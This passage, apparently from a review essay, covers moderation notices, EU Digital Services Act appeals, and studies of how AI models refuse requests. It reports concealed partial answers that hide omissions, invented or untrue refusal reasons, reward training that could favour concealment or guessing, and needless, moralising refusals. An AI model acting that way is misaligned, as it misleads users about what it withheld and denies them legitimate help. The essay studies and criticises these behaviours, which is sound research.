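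The main weakness of the vignettes is that participants haven't lost a post of their own. Gonçalves and colleagues' participants rated the removals 5.45 out of 7 for fairness on average, whereas most of the Reddit users who had lost a post thought the removal unfair. The Reddit posts were surely less offensive on average, but it is also easier to approve of a rule when it applies to someone else. Gonçalves and colleagues warn that the effects on people who lose their own posts could be stronger or even reversed. Some experiments are even further from real experience. Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, asked 3,000 Americans to rate the legitimacy of hypothetical juries that would decide whether content was harmfully misleading. Such ratings can help a platform choose who should make its decisions, but it can't use them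 to predict how an angry user will react to a decision.

Participants in vignette experiments also can't break the rule again or leave the platform, so these studies can't measure recidivism or disengagement. A message that raises fairness ratings by a third of a point might not change anyone's behavior.

Researchers have good reason to use bystanders, since, as Gonçalves and colleagues point out, it would be unethical to have people write hate speech in order to delete it. Studies of refusals can avoid this problem by using harmless questions. A researcher can ask participants to bring their own, have an assistant decline some at random, and record whether people rephrase, give up or go elsewhere.

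## Official records of stated reasons and appeals

European Union law now requires several of the features that researchers varied in those experiments. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires online platforms to give users reasons when they restrict a post, to reconsider if the user complains, and to cooperate with outside bodies that settle disputes. The resulting records cover far more decisions than any study, but nobody collected them to test which notices work.

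### What a platform must tell the user

Article 17 applies to hosting services, meaning companies that store information at a user's request. These companies must send a user a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when they restrict something the user has provided because they consider it illegal or against their terms. Restrictions include removing a post, demoting it (as in shadowbanning), cutting off payments (as in demonetising a video), suspending all or part of the service, and suspending an account. A company need not send a statement if it has no contact details for the user, or if the content is deceptive commercial material posted in bulk.

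The table compares the required contents with the invented notice to the Reddit user whose photographs showed a landlord's address.

| Article 17 requires | The landlord notice |
|---|---|
| The type of restriction and, where relevant, its duration and the countries it covers | Says that moderators removed the post |
| The facts relied on, including whether someone reported the post | Points to the second photo and says that a filter flagged it |
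| Any use of automation to find the content or make the decision | Mentions the filter and the volunteer who confirmed the removal |
| For illegal content, the law in question and why the content breaks it | Does not apply |
| For a breach of the terms, the rule and why the content breaks it | Names Rule 4 and the address and phone number |
| The ways to contest the decision: a complaint to the platform, an outside body, the courts | Offers only a reply to the moderators |

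The notice falls short of Article 17 only in the last row. It otherwise exceeds the article's requirements by giving the rule's purpose, warning of the penalty for another violation and suggesting how to fix the post. Article 17 is mainly meant to help users contest decisions, so it requires the information to be as precise as reasonably possible. That precision might also help the YouTuber who re-edited his film clips 17 times. YouTube already gives timestamps for copyright disputes, so it would be hard to argue that it can't reasonably give them for other restrictions.

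Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform, electronically and free of charge. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. The platform must make it easy to submit a well-supported complaint, reverse its decision if the complaint provides sufficient grounds, and give reasons for its answer. Qualified staff must supervise these decisions, which can't be fully automated.

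Article 21 lets users take the dispute to any outside body that a national regulator has certified, even if they haven't complained to the platform first. The body normally has 90 days to decide and can charge the user at most a nominal fee. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. The platform has to take part in good faith but doesn't have to follow the decision. The user can still go to court. Small companies are exempt from Articles 20 and 21, but not from Article 17.

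These duties resemble the advice from procedural justice theory, since they give users a chance to state their case and access to a neutral decision-maker. But the law doesn't regulate courtesy, so a platform could comply with all three articles and still send users very cold messages.

### What the public database shows

Online platforms must also send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. They choose from menus to record the kind of restriction, the broad category of violation and any use of automation. In their own words, they describe the facts, the rule and how it applies to the post.

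Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA's Transparency Database*, audited all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. The platforms only partly followed the intended structure, and a notable share of the data was inconsistent, most of all for X, formerly Twitter. Kaushal and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, analysed 131 million records from November 2023 and concluded that the database's design gives platforms a lot of discretion over how much they disclose. Both audits cover the first few months, when platforms were still adapting, but Shahi, Tessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database*, found that transparency problems persisted in 1.58 billion records from the eight months around the 2024 European elections.

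The database also doesn't contain the posts themselves. If a platform gives "harassment" as the reason for a million removals, a researcher can see that the reason is vague but not whether it was right. Even a detailed explanation could be wrong about the post.

None of these audits tested whether users understood the statements. Traficom came closer in its Finnish survey, but it asked whether people had received reasons, not whether they understood them. Researchers could test understanding fairly cheaply by showing people real statements alongside the posts and asking which rule the author had broken and what the author should change. They could then compare statements that satisfy Article 17 with shorter ones that also suggest a correction.

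### How often users appeal and win

*Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems in the Act's first two years. Platforms reversed about 30 per cent of them, or nearly 50 million. In the CEDMO survey, users said that only 20 per cent of their appeals had succeeded. The survey counted people and relied on their memories. The official figure counts decisions, so a few users with many successful appeals could raise it.

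The share of decisions that users contest is harder to estimate. If the eight platforms in Shahi, Tessa and colleagues' study had continued at the same rate for two years, they would have made about 4.7 billion decisions. The 165 million contested decisions would be 3.5 per cent of that total, and the true share should be lower because the 165 million include appeals on other platforms. In the CEDMO survey, 39 per cent of affected users had appealed. Both figures can be right, since a user may have many posts removed, notice only some of the removals and appeal once.

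A 30 per cent reversal rate doesn't mean that 30 per cent of removals are mistakes, because the rate depends on who appeals.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken removals | 400 | 2,000 |
| Correct removals | 9,600 | 8,000 |
| Appeals against mistaken removals | 100 (25%) | 200 (10%) |
| Appeals against correct removals | 240 (2.5%) | 480 (6%) |
| Total appeals | 340 | 680 |
| Appeals that succeed | 100 (29%) | 200 (29%) |
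| Share of all removals that were mistaken | 4% | 20% |

Both platforms reverse 29 per cent of the decisions that users appeal, although Platform B makes five times as many mistakes. Users on Platform A appeal ten times as often after a mistaken removal as after a correct one, while on Platform B they appeal less than twice as often. The general relationship is:

odds of reversal = odds that a removal was mistaken × (appeal rate after mistaken removals ÷ appeal rate after correct removals)

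For Platform A, this gives (400 ÷ 9,600) × (25 ÷ 2.5), or about 0.42, which is 100 successful appeals for every 240 unsuccessful ones.

Better notices could therefore raise a platform's reversal rate without any increase in mistakes. If Platform B began naming the rule and the offending passage, more of the people it had wronged might realise they had a case, and some of the others might decide not to appeal. Real reviewers also make mistakes, which can push the rate in either direction. An AI company would face the same problem if it counted how often its assistant changes its answer after a user objects, because the count would miss users who accept a mistaken refusal and look elsewhere.

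### Decisions by outside bodies

Users who go to an outside body win much more often. Appeals Centre Europe, one such body based in Dublin, reports in *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) that it received 43,000 disputes between October 2025 and September 2026. Where it could review the content, it overturned 74 per cent of the platforms' decisions, up from 59 per cent in its previous report.

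The 74 per cent figure combines two opposite errors, because people can dispute a platform's decision to leave a post up as well as a decision to remove one. In more than 1,000 cases where users had reported a suspected scam and the platform had left it up, the centre found that 86 per cent of the content broke the platform's rules, according to EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026). Such cases count towards the 74 per cent but don't show that the platform removed anything by mistake.

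The figure also leaves out disputes where the centre couldn't see the content. The centre asked Google for more than 850 items that were no longer public and received two. Suspended users often have the same difficulty, although Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has improved somewhat. Platforms might supply content more quickly when they expect to win or when the dispute is simple, so the missing cases might have turned out differently.

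Users who win an outside appeal may still not get their post back. Appeals Centre Europe reports that it is unclear how far platforms carry out its decisions. A notice that mentions outside review but omits that the result isn't binding could therefore give users too much hope.

### Meta's appeal form

In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta did not let Facebook and Instagram users challenge its decisions effectively. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026), users could not explain why they were appealing or supply evidence. For example, someone whose Facebook page Meta had blocked couldn't attach a document to prove it was theirs.

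Meta offered to change the form, and on 30 November 2026 the Commission made Meta's commitments legally binding (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Meta has four months to add a text box and let users attach up to three files. The Commission has closed this part of its investigation but told the German news site netzpolitik.org that this is not a finding that Meta complies with the rules. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, reports that the Commission can open new proceedings but has none under way on Meta's moderation decisions or complaint system.

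Martha Dimitratou, whose organisation Repro Uncensored documented more than 700 reports of online censorship in Europe in 2026, wants to know who will examine the new evidence and how much of the process Meta will automate. A text box doesn't help users if nobody considers what they write in it. Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios's online experiment also gives little reason to expect that the new form will make decisions feel fairer. The form is more likely to help correct mistakes, particularly when the evidence lies outside the post, such as who owns a page.

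The change will let researchers compare appeals before and after it. They would need to track the number and type of appeals as well as the reversal rate, because an easier form may attract more hopeless complaints, which could lower the rate even if Meta corrected more mistakes than before.

### Naming the rule and letting users delete

Meta's Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that Meta funds to review some of its decisions, has pressed the company about its removal notices since its first rulings. One of those rulings concerned a quotation attributed to Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, which Facebook had removed as support for a dangerous organisation. The Board found that the post did not support Nazi ideas and overturned the removal. In 2021 it recommended that Facebook always tell users which specific rule it was enforcing.

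In another case from that year, Facebook had removed a comment for calling another user a "cowardly bot" in an argument about protests in support of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The Board recommended that when the problem is a single insulting word or phrase, Facebook should tell the user this so that they can repost the rest. An assistant could similarly name the one detail it won't provide and answer the rest of the question.

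Meta later introduced messages telling users that a post might break its rules and letting them delete it before the company acted. In its annual report for 2023, the Board says that Meta showed these messages for more than 100 million pieces of content over 12 weeks, and that users deleted their posts more than 20 per cent of the time. These figures come from Meta, and there is no comparison group for the deletion rate. Some users may have recognised a mistake, while others probably just wanted to avoid a penalty. The rate also doesn't show whether users broke fewer rules afterwards, which Twitter's randomised experiment with prompts did measure for offensive replies.

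### Whether these duties reach an assistant's refusals

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" and Reddit a "very large online platform" under the Digital Services Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Reddit lets users spread their posts to the public, as the law firm Burges Salmon points out, whereas ChatGPT qualified because it can search the web. The two labels carry different duties, and Articles 20 and 21 of the Act apply only to online platforms. OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, must meet further obligations by January 2027, such as assessing and reducing risks to fundamental rights. None of these requires it to explain a refusal to the user who received it.

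Article 17's duty to give reasons probably doesn't cover ordinary refusals. After a refusal, the prompt is still in the conversation, and the same person can read it as before. The company has withheld an answer that its own system would have written, not restricted something the user had stored. This reading fits the text better, but a court could disagree. ChatGPT stores conversations, so part of the service may count as hosting. The prompt is information the user provided, and declining it could be described as suspending the service "in part".

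The case for applying Article 17 is stronger when a company suspends someone's account because of what they typed, since the article expressly covers accounts. It is also stronger when a company takes down something users published through an assistant, such as a shared conversation, because that is a removal in the usual sense.

An assistant built into a social network might be treated differently. A Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* said the conclusion about ChatGPT would have been different if it had been part of a social network, as Grok is part of X. But Article 17 protects what users post, and it isn't clear that this protection extends to their requests to the chatbot.

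The Act may affect refusals less directly. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that ChatGPT's chat function could count as a system related to its search engine, in which case OpenAI would have to include the chat function in its risk assessment. OpenAI might then have to consider whether its assistant wrongly refuses questions on certain subjects or from certain groups. Approved researchers can also request data to study such risks. That could eventually give them records of refusals comparable to the Reddit logs, although private conversations would need much stricter protection than public posts.

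### The human-rights case for a duty to explain

A legal duty to explain refusals would need a justification beyond the wording of the current Act. *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (Wisniak, 2025), a report for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), provides part of one, though it is about platforms that use language models to moderate posts. International law entitles people whose rights have been violated to an effective remedy. Under the United Nations' principles on business and human rights, companies that cause such harm should stop it and provide a way for people to complain. Wisniak suggests that language models could help by explaining why a platform removed a post, pointing to the offending part and proposing a correction.

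This argument applies to refusals only if a refusal can violate someone's rights. The most relevant right is the freedom to seek and receive information. The nurse who asked about paracetamol would struggle to claim a violation, because the figure is in the reference books on her ward. Someone with no other private way to ask about contraception has a better claim, as does a group whose harmless questions an assistant refuses more often than other people's. In those cases giving a reason matters, because without it the user can't tell whether to rephrase, complain or look elsewhere.

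Opponents can reply that a private company has no general obligation to answer a question, and that a full statement of reasons would sometimes be longer than the answer. Detailed reasons could also help people get around the rule. Wisniak raises the more basic problem that a language model's explanation may misrepresent the decision or the policy behind it. If a separate filter had blocked the nurse's request and the assistant made up a reason, she would be worse off than if it had told her only that a filter was responsible.

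Wisniak warns that automating appeals against automated decisions could create a self-perpetuating loop. She would let language models sort appeals but not decide them. Human review of every disputed refusal would be expensive, and company staff would have to read private conversations, possibly about health or sex. Human review is easier to justify for a suspended account, where the user stands to lose much more. For single refusals, regular audits using test questions would protect more people than an appeal form, because they can also find mistakes that nobody complains about.

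## Experiments and preference data on assistants' refusals

Researchers have only recently begun to test refusals directly instead of extrapolating from removal notices. In an early comparison, *As an AI language model, I cannot*, Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) tested a brief denial that gave no reason against factual, diverting and opinionated ones. The assistant declined requests because of technical limits in one study and because of policy in the other. Participants generally liked the diverting style. They found the brief denial more frustrating than the other styles, and less useful, appropriate and relevant, which matches the complaints of people who received stock replies from platforms.

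### Partial compliance

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Let Them Down Easy!* that people much preferred *partial compliance* to a refusal. In partial compliance, the assistant gives general information but leaves out the details that could enable harm. They had GPT-4o write five responses to each of 20 questions: a full answer, a partial answer, an offer of help with a related topic (redirection), a refusal with a reason, and a direct refusal such as "I can't answer that". They then asked 480 people in the United States to rate eight responses each, for a total of 3,840 evaluations.

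The table shows how far each response scored above or below a full answer on seven-point scales.

| Response | Satisfaction | Transparency | Ethical appropriateness | Willingness to use again | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial compliance | −1.41 | −0.94 | −0.62 | −1.21 | +1.11 |
| Refusal with a reason | −2.68 | −1.10 | −1.45 | −2.19 | +2.31 |
| Redirection | −2.74 | −1.77 | −1.71 | −2.25 | +2.27 |
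| Direct refusal | −3.45 | −2.63 | −2.36 | −2.98 | +2.85 |

Partial compliance reduced both the loss of satisfaction and the rise in frustration by about 60 per cent compared with a direct refusal. Giving a reason helped less. It helped most with transparency, where it removed more than half of the loss.

The choice of questions probably exaggerates these differences. All the questions sounded harmless, such as "How do vaccines work?" and "What are the benefits of a balanced diet?" A flat refusal to explain vaccines looks like a malfunction, so it seems worse than a dull, vague explanation. The results are therefore more relevant to needless refusals than to requests where the user wants exactly the detail that is dangerous.

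More seriously, the partial answers hid the fact that information was being withheld, much as a shadowban hides a restriction from the user. Zheng and colleagues told GPT-4o to make these answers appear cooperative and not to say that anything was missing. Participants noticed that the answers were incomplete but could not know that this was deliberate. They still rated them as slightly more transparent than refusals that openly gave a reason.

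Partial compliance doesn't have to be concealed. Suppose the nurse who asked about paracetamol received this reply:

> Too much paracetamol can cause serious liver damage, sometimes before the person feels very ill, so anyone who may have taken an overdose needs urgent medical care. I've left out the specific amount because someone could use it to hurt themselves. Your ward's clinical reference will have it.

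The last two sentences tell her what is missing, why, and where to find it. Without them, she might think the assistant had misunderstood her question or didn't know the answer. Zheng and colleagues didn't test partial compliance that openly says what it leaves out, as this reply does, so we can't tell from their results how much of its appeal comes from the useful information and how much from hiding the refusal.

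### Whether the user's motive matters

Each participant in this experiment played a role. A participant asking for classic jokes, for example, played either a humorist compiling a coffee-table book or a person who wanted jokes to use against a particular group. Zheng and colleagues report that these motives had a negligible effect on ratings, and conclude that developers should focus on writing thoughtful refusals instead of detecting intent.

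They also report an exception, that people with a harmful motive reacted *more* negatively to refusals than people with a harmless one. This appears to be a statistical mistake. Half of the participants received full answers to their harmless requests and refusals to their harmful ones, and the other half received the reverse. The researchers' regression included the type of response, the motive, the combination of the two, and whether the response suited the motive. But the first three variables determine the last, since a refusal suits a harmful motive and a full answer suits a harmless one. The regression therefore can't separate their effects, and its individual coefficients are arbitrary. Their sums are still meaningful, and they indicate that people with a harmful motive reacted less negatively to refusals. The next table gives these sums, measured relative to a full answer to someone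 with a harmless motive.

| Response | Satisfaction, harmless motive | Satisfaction, harmful motive | Appropriateness, harmless motive | Appropriateness, harmful motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.31 |
| Partial compliance | −1.56 | −1.58 | −0.66 | −0.87 |
| Redirection | −3.01 | −2.80 | −2.02 | −1.72 |
| Refusal with a reason | −3.16 | −2.54 | −1.92 | −1.28 |
| Direct refusal | −3.94 | −3.28 | −3.05 | −1.97 |

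For a direct refusal to someone with a harmless motive, for instance, the satisfaction figure is the sum of −3.14 for the refusal and −0.80 for the mismatch. These sums have no significance tests of their own, but the pattern fits common sense. When people had a harmful motive, they thought a direct refusal about one point more appropriate and were less dissatisfied with it, and they thought a full answer slightly less appropriate. The two differences partly cancel out, which helps explain why motive seemed not to matter on average.

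The type of response still mattered much more than the user's motive, so the advice to write better refusals stands. But detecting intent matters too, because a mistaken refusal annoys people more than a justified one. There was a hint of this in the Reddit survey, where people who had read the rules before posting were less likely to call their removal fair. However, the participants in Zheng and colleagues' study were only role-playing, and the researchers couldn't check how well they kept to their roles.

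### Choices between two answers

Chatbot Arena, a public website later renamed LMArena and now called Arena, provides evidence from people making their own requests. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two AI models side by side, and picks the better one or declares a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these comparisons. Pasch labelled 3,500 responses by hand and used them to train a program to classify the rest. When tested on responses it hadn't seen, the program classified 88 per cent of them correctly.

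An *ethical* refusal cites harm, law or propriety, while a *technical* one cites a lack of information or ability. In a disclaimer, the model mentions such a concern but attempts the task anyway. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Response | Share of all responses | Won | Tied | Lost | Won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87 | 36 | 31 | 33 | – |
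| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 1 | 38 | 28 | 34 | 27 |
| Answer with a technical disclaimer | 6 | 30 | 31 | 39 | 25 |
| Technical refusal | 3 | 16 | 39 | 46 | 13 |
| Ethical refusal | 3 | 8 | 41 | 51 | 4 |

An ethical refusal lowered a model's chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical one by 21, after adjustment for the models involved, the type of response each gave, and the length and relevance of both answers. Employees likewise took bad news better with an excuse ("I couldn't") than with a justification ("I shouldn't"). But the two kinds of refusal answer different prompts, so the competing answers may differ too. A model that declines to give today's gold price because it has no live data may be competing with nothing better than a guess, while one that declines to write a rude joke may well be competing with a model that wrote it.

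Answers with an ethical disclaimer beat ordinary answers 27 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for ethical refusals. People evidently tolerate an assistant stating its reservations if it also gives some help. This is encouraging for assistants that help with only part of a request and say so, although some of the answers with disclaimers may have left nothing out.

Pasch also looked for features that softened the penalty. Ethical refusals that were one standard deviation longer had a 9-point higher chance of winning, and a similar increase in how closely the refusal matched the prompt's subject went with a 1.6-point rise. Pasch recommends including reasons and alternatives, which make a refusal longer. However, length went with a rise of about 8 points across all kinds of responses, so people may prefer longer answers in general. But on Reddit, longer removal explanations went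 with more repeat removals. Both findings could be true, because people can prefer a longer message without changing what they do next.

People were also more tolerant of refusals when the problem with the prompt was obvious. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 30 per cent of the prompts that received an ethical refusal. Refusals of flagged prompts lost 43 per cent of their comparisons, while refusals of the others, which included jokes and questions about cheating in video games, lost 55 per cent. This fits the recalculated ratings from Zheng and colleagues' experiment, in which people minded a refusal less when they had given cause for it.

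These win rates overstate how much users dislike refusals in ordinary use, where they don't see another model's answer beside the refusal. They also don't measure whether a refusal was right. Someone who wants instructions for a crime will vote for the model that supplies them, and that vote counts as much as one from someone whose harmless question a model misread and refused.

People who dislike a refusal can also take their question elsewhere. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) used LMArena data to estimate how refusals affect which model people choose and whether they make safe or risky requests. Proprietary models gave better answers and had larger market shares, but refused more often than open-source models. They estimated that this strictness lets weaker open-source models compete for risky requests. Proprietary models could gain market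 share if a regulator required every model to refuse the same things.

A refusal may therefore make a company lose a user, much as a removal may drive someone off a platform. If that user then gets the same information from a less restrictive model, the refusal prevents no harm. However, the market shares are estimates from a statistical model, and picking the better of two free answers is easier than changing the assistant one uses every day.

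### Rare and frequent refusals

In most of this research, people judge one refusal at a time, but regular users may see many. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people an AI's responses to 18 questions each. Each person saw zero, two or four refusals. Half of the remaining responses were true and half were false. Half of the groups that saw refusals were given a reason each time, and the other half were told only that the AI was unable to answer.

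When there were two refusals, giving a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When there were four, it raised satisfaction from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Nahar and colleagues conclude that explanations can make up for an occasional refusal but not for frequent ones.

Repetition may explain part of this. The AI gave only two reasons for refusing, that it couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. People who saw two refusals read each reason once, and people who saw four read each one twice. Those who saw four may have tired of the wording rather than the refusals, just as Twitter users increasingly ignored a prompt they had seen before. An experiment with four differently worded reasons could separate the two explanations. Moreover, in a questionnaire after the last question,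 people who had received reasons were less negative about AI refusals in general, and this benefit didn't differ significantly between those who saw two refusals and those who saw four.

The reasons given also concerned the AI's lack of information, not policy. Someone who reads such a reason four times may decide that the AI isn't very capable. Being told as often that a request is unsafe may instead make them feel under suspicion, which could wear out their patience sooner. The experiment can't show whether explanations for policy refusals lose their effect at the same rate. Its "rare" refusals also weren't especially rare, at one in nine responses, compared with about one in 17 for ethical and technical refusals together in Pasch's data.

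People's overall opinion of an AI that admitted when it didn't know didn't differ significantly from their opinion of one that never refused. Participants also rated the answers of the AI that sometimes refused as no more accurate. People with a strong dislike of uncertainty preferred the AI that always answered, and they were also worse at telling its true answers from its false ones.

Most worryingly, participants were more satisfied with the false answers than with refusals, even though they recognised that the false answers were less accurate than the true ones.

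### Moralising

The lower win rate of ethical refusals may be partly due to their tone. In *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, Zappavigna (2025) found that chatbots declining unsafe requests typically apologised first and then instructed the user about what was "important" and "not appropriate".

The apologies have since largely disappeared. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and used another model, GPT-5.5, to classify the 3,200 responses. They found that OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90 per cent of their refusals, while those released by early 2026 did so in 4 per cent or fewer. Both companies have released newer models since.

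Li and colleagues also found that 70 per cent of all refusals appealed to ethics or the law, 23 per cent gave no reason, 6 per cent cited the model's own rules, and 1 per cent cited a lack of ability. Under advice based on procedural justice, platforms should name the rule they are applying, but assistants hardly ever do. How a refusal is explained affects who appears to be at fault. "That request is unethical" judges the user, while "I don't give out home addresses, because people have used them to harass others" also gives an ethical reason but describes a limit that applies to everyone.

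More than half of the refusals offered help with something else, and 39 per cent provided an alternative. Other attempts at kindness may have backfired. When a user asked where to stab someone in order to paralyse them, Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined and suggested talking to a mental health professional. Li and colleagues argue that such concern can itself be judgemental, because it can imply that the user is ill. The suggestion is reasonable for a person who does want to hurt someone, but a crime writer would probably find it insulting.

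About 40 per cent of refusals to requests about suicide and self-harm described the request or the intention behind it as wrong. Clinical guidance advises being non-judgemental, since many people who are suicidal or self-harming already feel ashamed. GPT-5.5, which classified the refusals, agreed with human coders about this language in 91 per cent of the 77 refusals used to check it, so the true share could be somewhat higher or lower.

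Li and colleagues didn't ask any users, so their findings don't show how users react. Pasch's figures can't isolate the effect of tone, because ethical and technical refusals also differ in what people had asked for. A better test would compare what people do after the same request is declined for the same reason, with and without a judgement of the user.

### Refusals when the user is in distress

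In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who used AI models for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. One user said her first refusals had felt like shaming and blaming. Another was chatting about how one drink now tired him more than it did when he was young. The assistant replied that it couldn't give medical advice and he should speak to a doctor, which made him feel treated like a child. A professional warned that someone already feeling hopeless might conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me".

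The users distinguished "hard" refusals, which are plain statements, from "soft" ones, which steer the conversation elsewhere. The woman who had felt shamed came to prefer hard refusals because she could tell that something she wrote had triggered them. She thought soft refusals might be gentler for newcomers, but she had learned to spot their stock phrases, and soft refusals made her doubt the rest of what the assistant wrote. She is only one person, but people who believed they had been shadowbanned developed similar suspicions. These suspicions are a reason for caution about concealed partial compliance. Participants in Zheng and colleagues' experiment each saw only one partial answer, so they had no chance to become suspicious.

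Users preferred wording that attributed the limitation to the system. The same woman approved of a message in which Replika, a companion chatbot, apologised that it was "still learning how to talk about this topic". This is an excuse rather than a justification, and it is untrue if the developer has simply ruled the topic out. Another user suggested a message that an assistant could honestly use, explaining that it can make mistakes and doesn't want the person to get hurt by one.

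Users and professionals disagreed more about referrals. Most professionals thought that sending people to human help was the safest course, even if it felt like rejection. Some users found the suggestion useless or frightening. One feared that calling 988, the American crisis line, could bring the police to her door. One professional proposed asking whether the person would be more likely to use a phone line or a text line, so that they still had a choice. Research on reactance also supports offering more than one option.

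Several users also wanted the assistant to ask what they meant before refusing. A question would have cleared up the misunderstanding about alcohol in one turn. It would be less effective against people willing to lie, although lying would at least take some effort.

The outcomes of refusals varied. One man was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later decided it had been right. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, which made the advice easy to follow. Another user switched to Google's Gemini and got at least some guidance there. In the survey, people rated the long-term effects of refusals at 4.07 on a seven-point scale from harmful to helpful, and the immediate effects at 3.49. They were mostly judging other people's experiences, taken from news reports and Reddit, where bad experiences are over-represented. But if the difference is real, ratings collected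 straight after a refusal will make it look worse than it turns out to be.

### What ratings miss, and what training on them could reward

Nearly all of this evidence concerns what people like or choose. Zheng and colleagues asked people how willing they would be to use the chatbot again, but didn't observe whether anyone came back. None of the experiments tested whether users understood what the assistant had declined and why, or followed them afterwards to see whether they reworded the request, gave up, or obtained the harmful details elsewhere. The lack of follow-up could matter, because in research on removals, neither a sense of fairness nor a thoughtful conversation with a chatbot reliably predicted what Reddit users did next.

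Ratings also matter because developers use them to train assistants. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of responses, and a second program, called a *reward model*, learns to predict which one they will prefer. The developer then adjusts the assistant so that its responses earn higher scores from the reward model. A common version assumes that:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

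Suppose 100 people compare a partial answer that hides its omissions with a refusal that states what is missing and why, and 80 prefer the partial answer. A reward model trained on these comparisons will score that answer higher by ln(80 ÷ 20), or about 1.4, and training will push the assistant towards concealment. This can happen even if the raters don't want assistants to hide things, because the partial answer looks helpful, the refusal is disappointing, and nothing shows the raters that the partial answer is incomplete. Raters also usually can't tell whether a stated reason is true, so an invented reason can score as high as an accurate one.

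Nahar and colleagues describe the same danger for factual questions. A model asked which city was Pennsylvania's capital in 1850 could respond that it isn't sure or wrongly name State College. If raters prefer a definite answer even when they doubt it, training will teach the model to guess.

Zheng and colleagues had five reward models and GPT-4o score the same kinds of response that people had rated. Partial compliance often scored lowest among the ways of declining, so the reward models hadn't learned to favour concealment. When the researchers added a harmful motive to a harmless-sounding question, most of the models switched from favouring full and partial answers to favouring direct refusals and refusals with a reason. Some ranked direct refusals highest, though people had liked them least.

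Zheng and colleagues regard this mismatch with users' preferences as a fault to correct, but it may partly be a safeguard. Their participants were most satisfied with a full answer even when they were playing someone with a harmful motive, so a reward model that copied their ratings exactly would train an assistant to comply. But a reward model that ranks "I can't answer that" first will train it to give refusals that users learn nothing from.

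Developers could reduce both problems by scoring what a refusal achieves as well as how much people like it. They could ask readers what the assistant declined to provide, why, and what the reader could do next, then check their answers. They could also give some testers a legitimate purpose and others a harmful one, let them all continue the conversation, and count how many in each group got what they wanted. A partial answer that hides what it left out would probably do badly on the first set of questions, even if people liked it.

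## How deployed assistants tell users that a request was blocked

Users of commercial AI tools have often had to guess why a request failed and whom to ask about it. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, read the policies of 14 American tools that generate text or images, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Midjourney. They collected most of the policies in September 2024. The policies clearly described an appeal short of legal action for only five tools, and those appeals mostly concerned restricted accounts, not blocked requests. Only three tools invited feedback from people who thought a block was wrong. The makers of DreamStudio, an image generator, advised anyone unhappy with a blurred picture to try a different prompt. The companies explained why they moderated only in general statements about safety and responsible development.

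Gao and colleagues then searched Reddit communities devoted to six of the tools for words such as "censor", "ban" and "refuse". They found 1,123 posts about moderation of creative work, such as fiction and pictures, and analysed 130 of them along with 3,839 comments. Because of those search terms, the posts can't show how often moderation goes wrong. Some users were glad that the filters stopped pornography and scams. But users of five of the six tools complained about unclear explanations, and users of three complained about appeals.

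Many of the complaints resemble those of people whose posts were removed. One ChatGPT user described redoing a message ten times to find the word that had triggered the filter, using up a limited allowance of messages, much like the YouTuber who kept re-editing his film clips. Another stopped using the image generator for fear of setting off arbitrary warnings. Someone banned by OpenAI over images waited five months to get the account back. A Midjourney user who appealed got a reply that the company's "AI moderator" had flagged the prompt as probably breaking the rules.

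Gao and colleagues recommend telling users which rule was at issue and at which stage the block happened. Knowing the stage helps users decide what to try next. If a filter blocked the prompt, they need to reword it. If it blocked a picture made from a harmless prompt, running the same prompt again may be enough, because image generators are partly random.

### Reasons that may not be the real ones

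An assistant can also give a clear reason that is false. Some users in Gao and colleagues' sample received explanations that made no sense, and one suspected that ChatGPT made something up from the prompt, because it had no access to the filter's decision. Another user asked why a filter had hidden one of four pencil sketches of foxes, and ChatGPT honestly replied that it didn't know.

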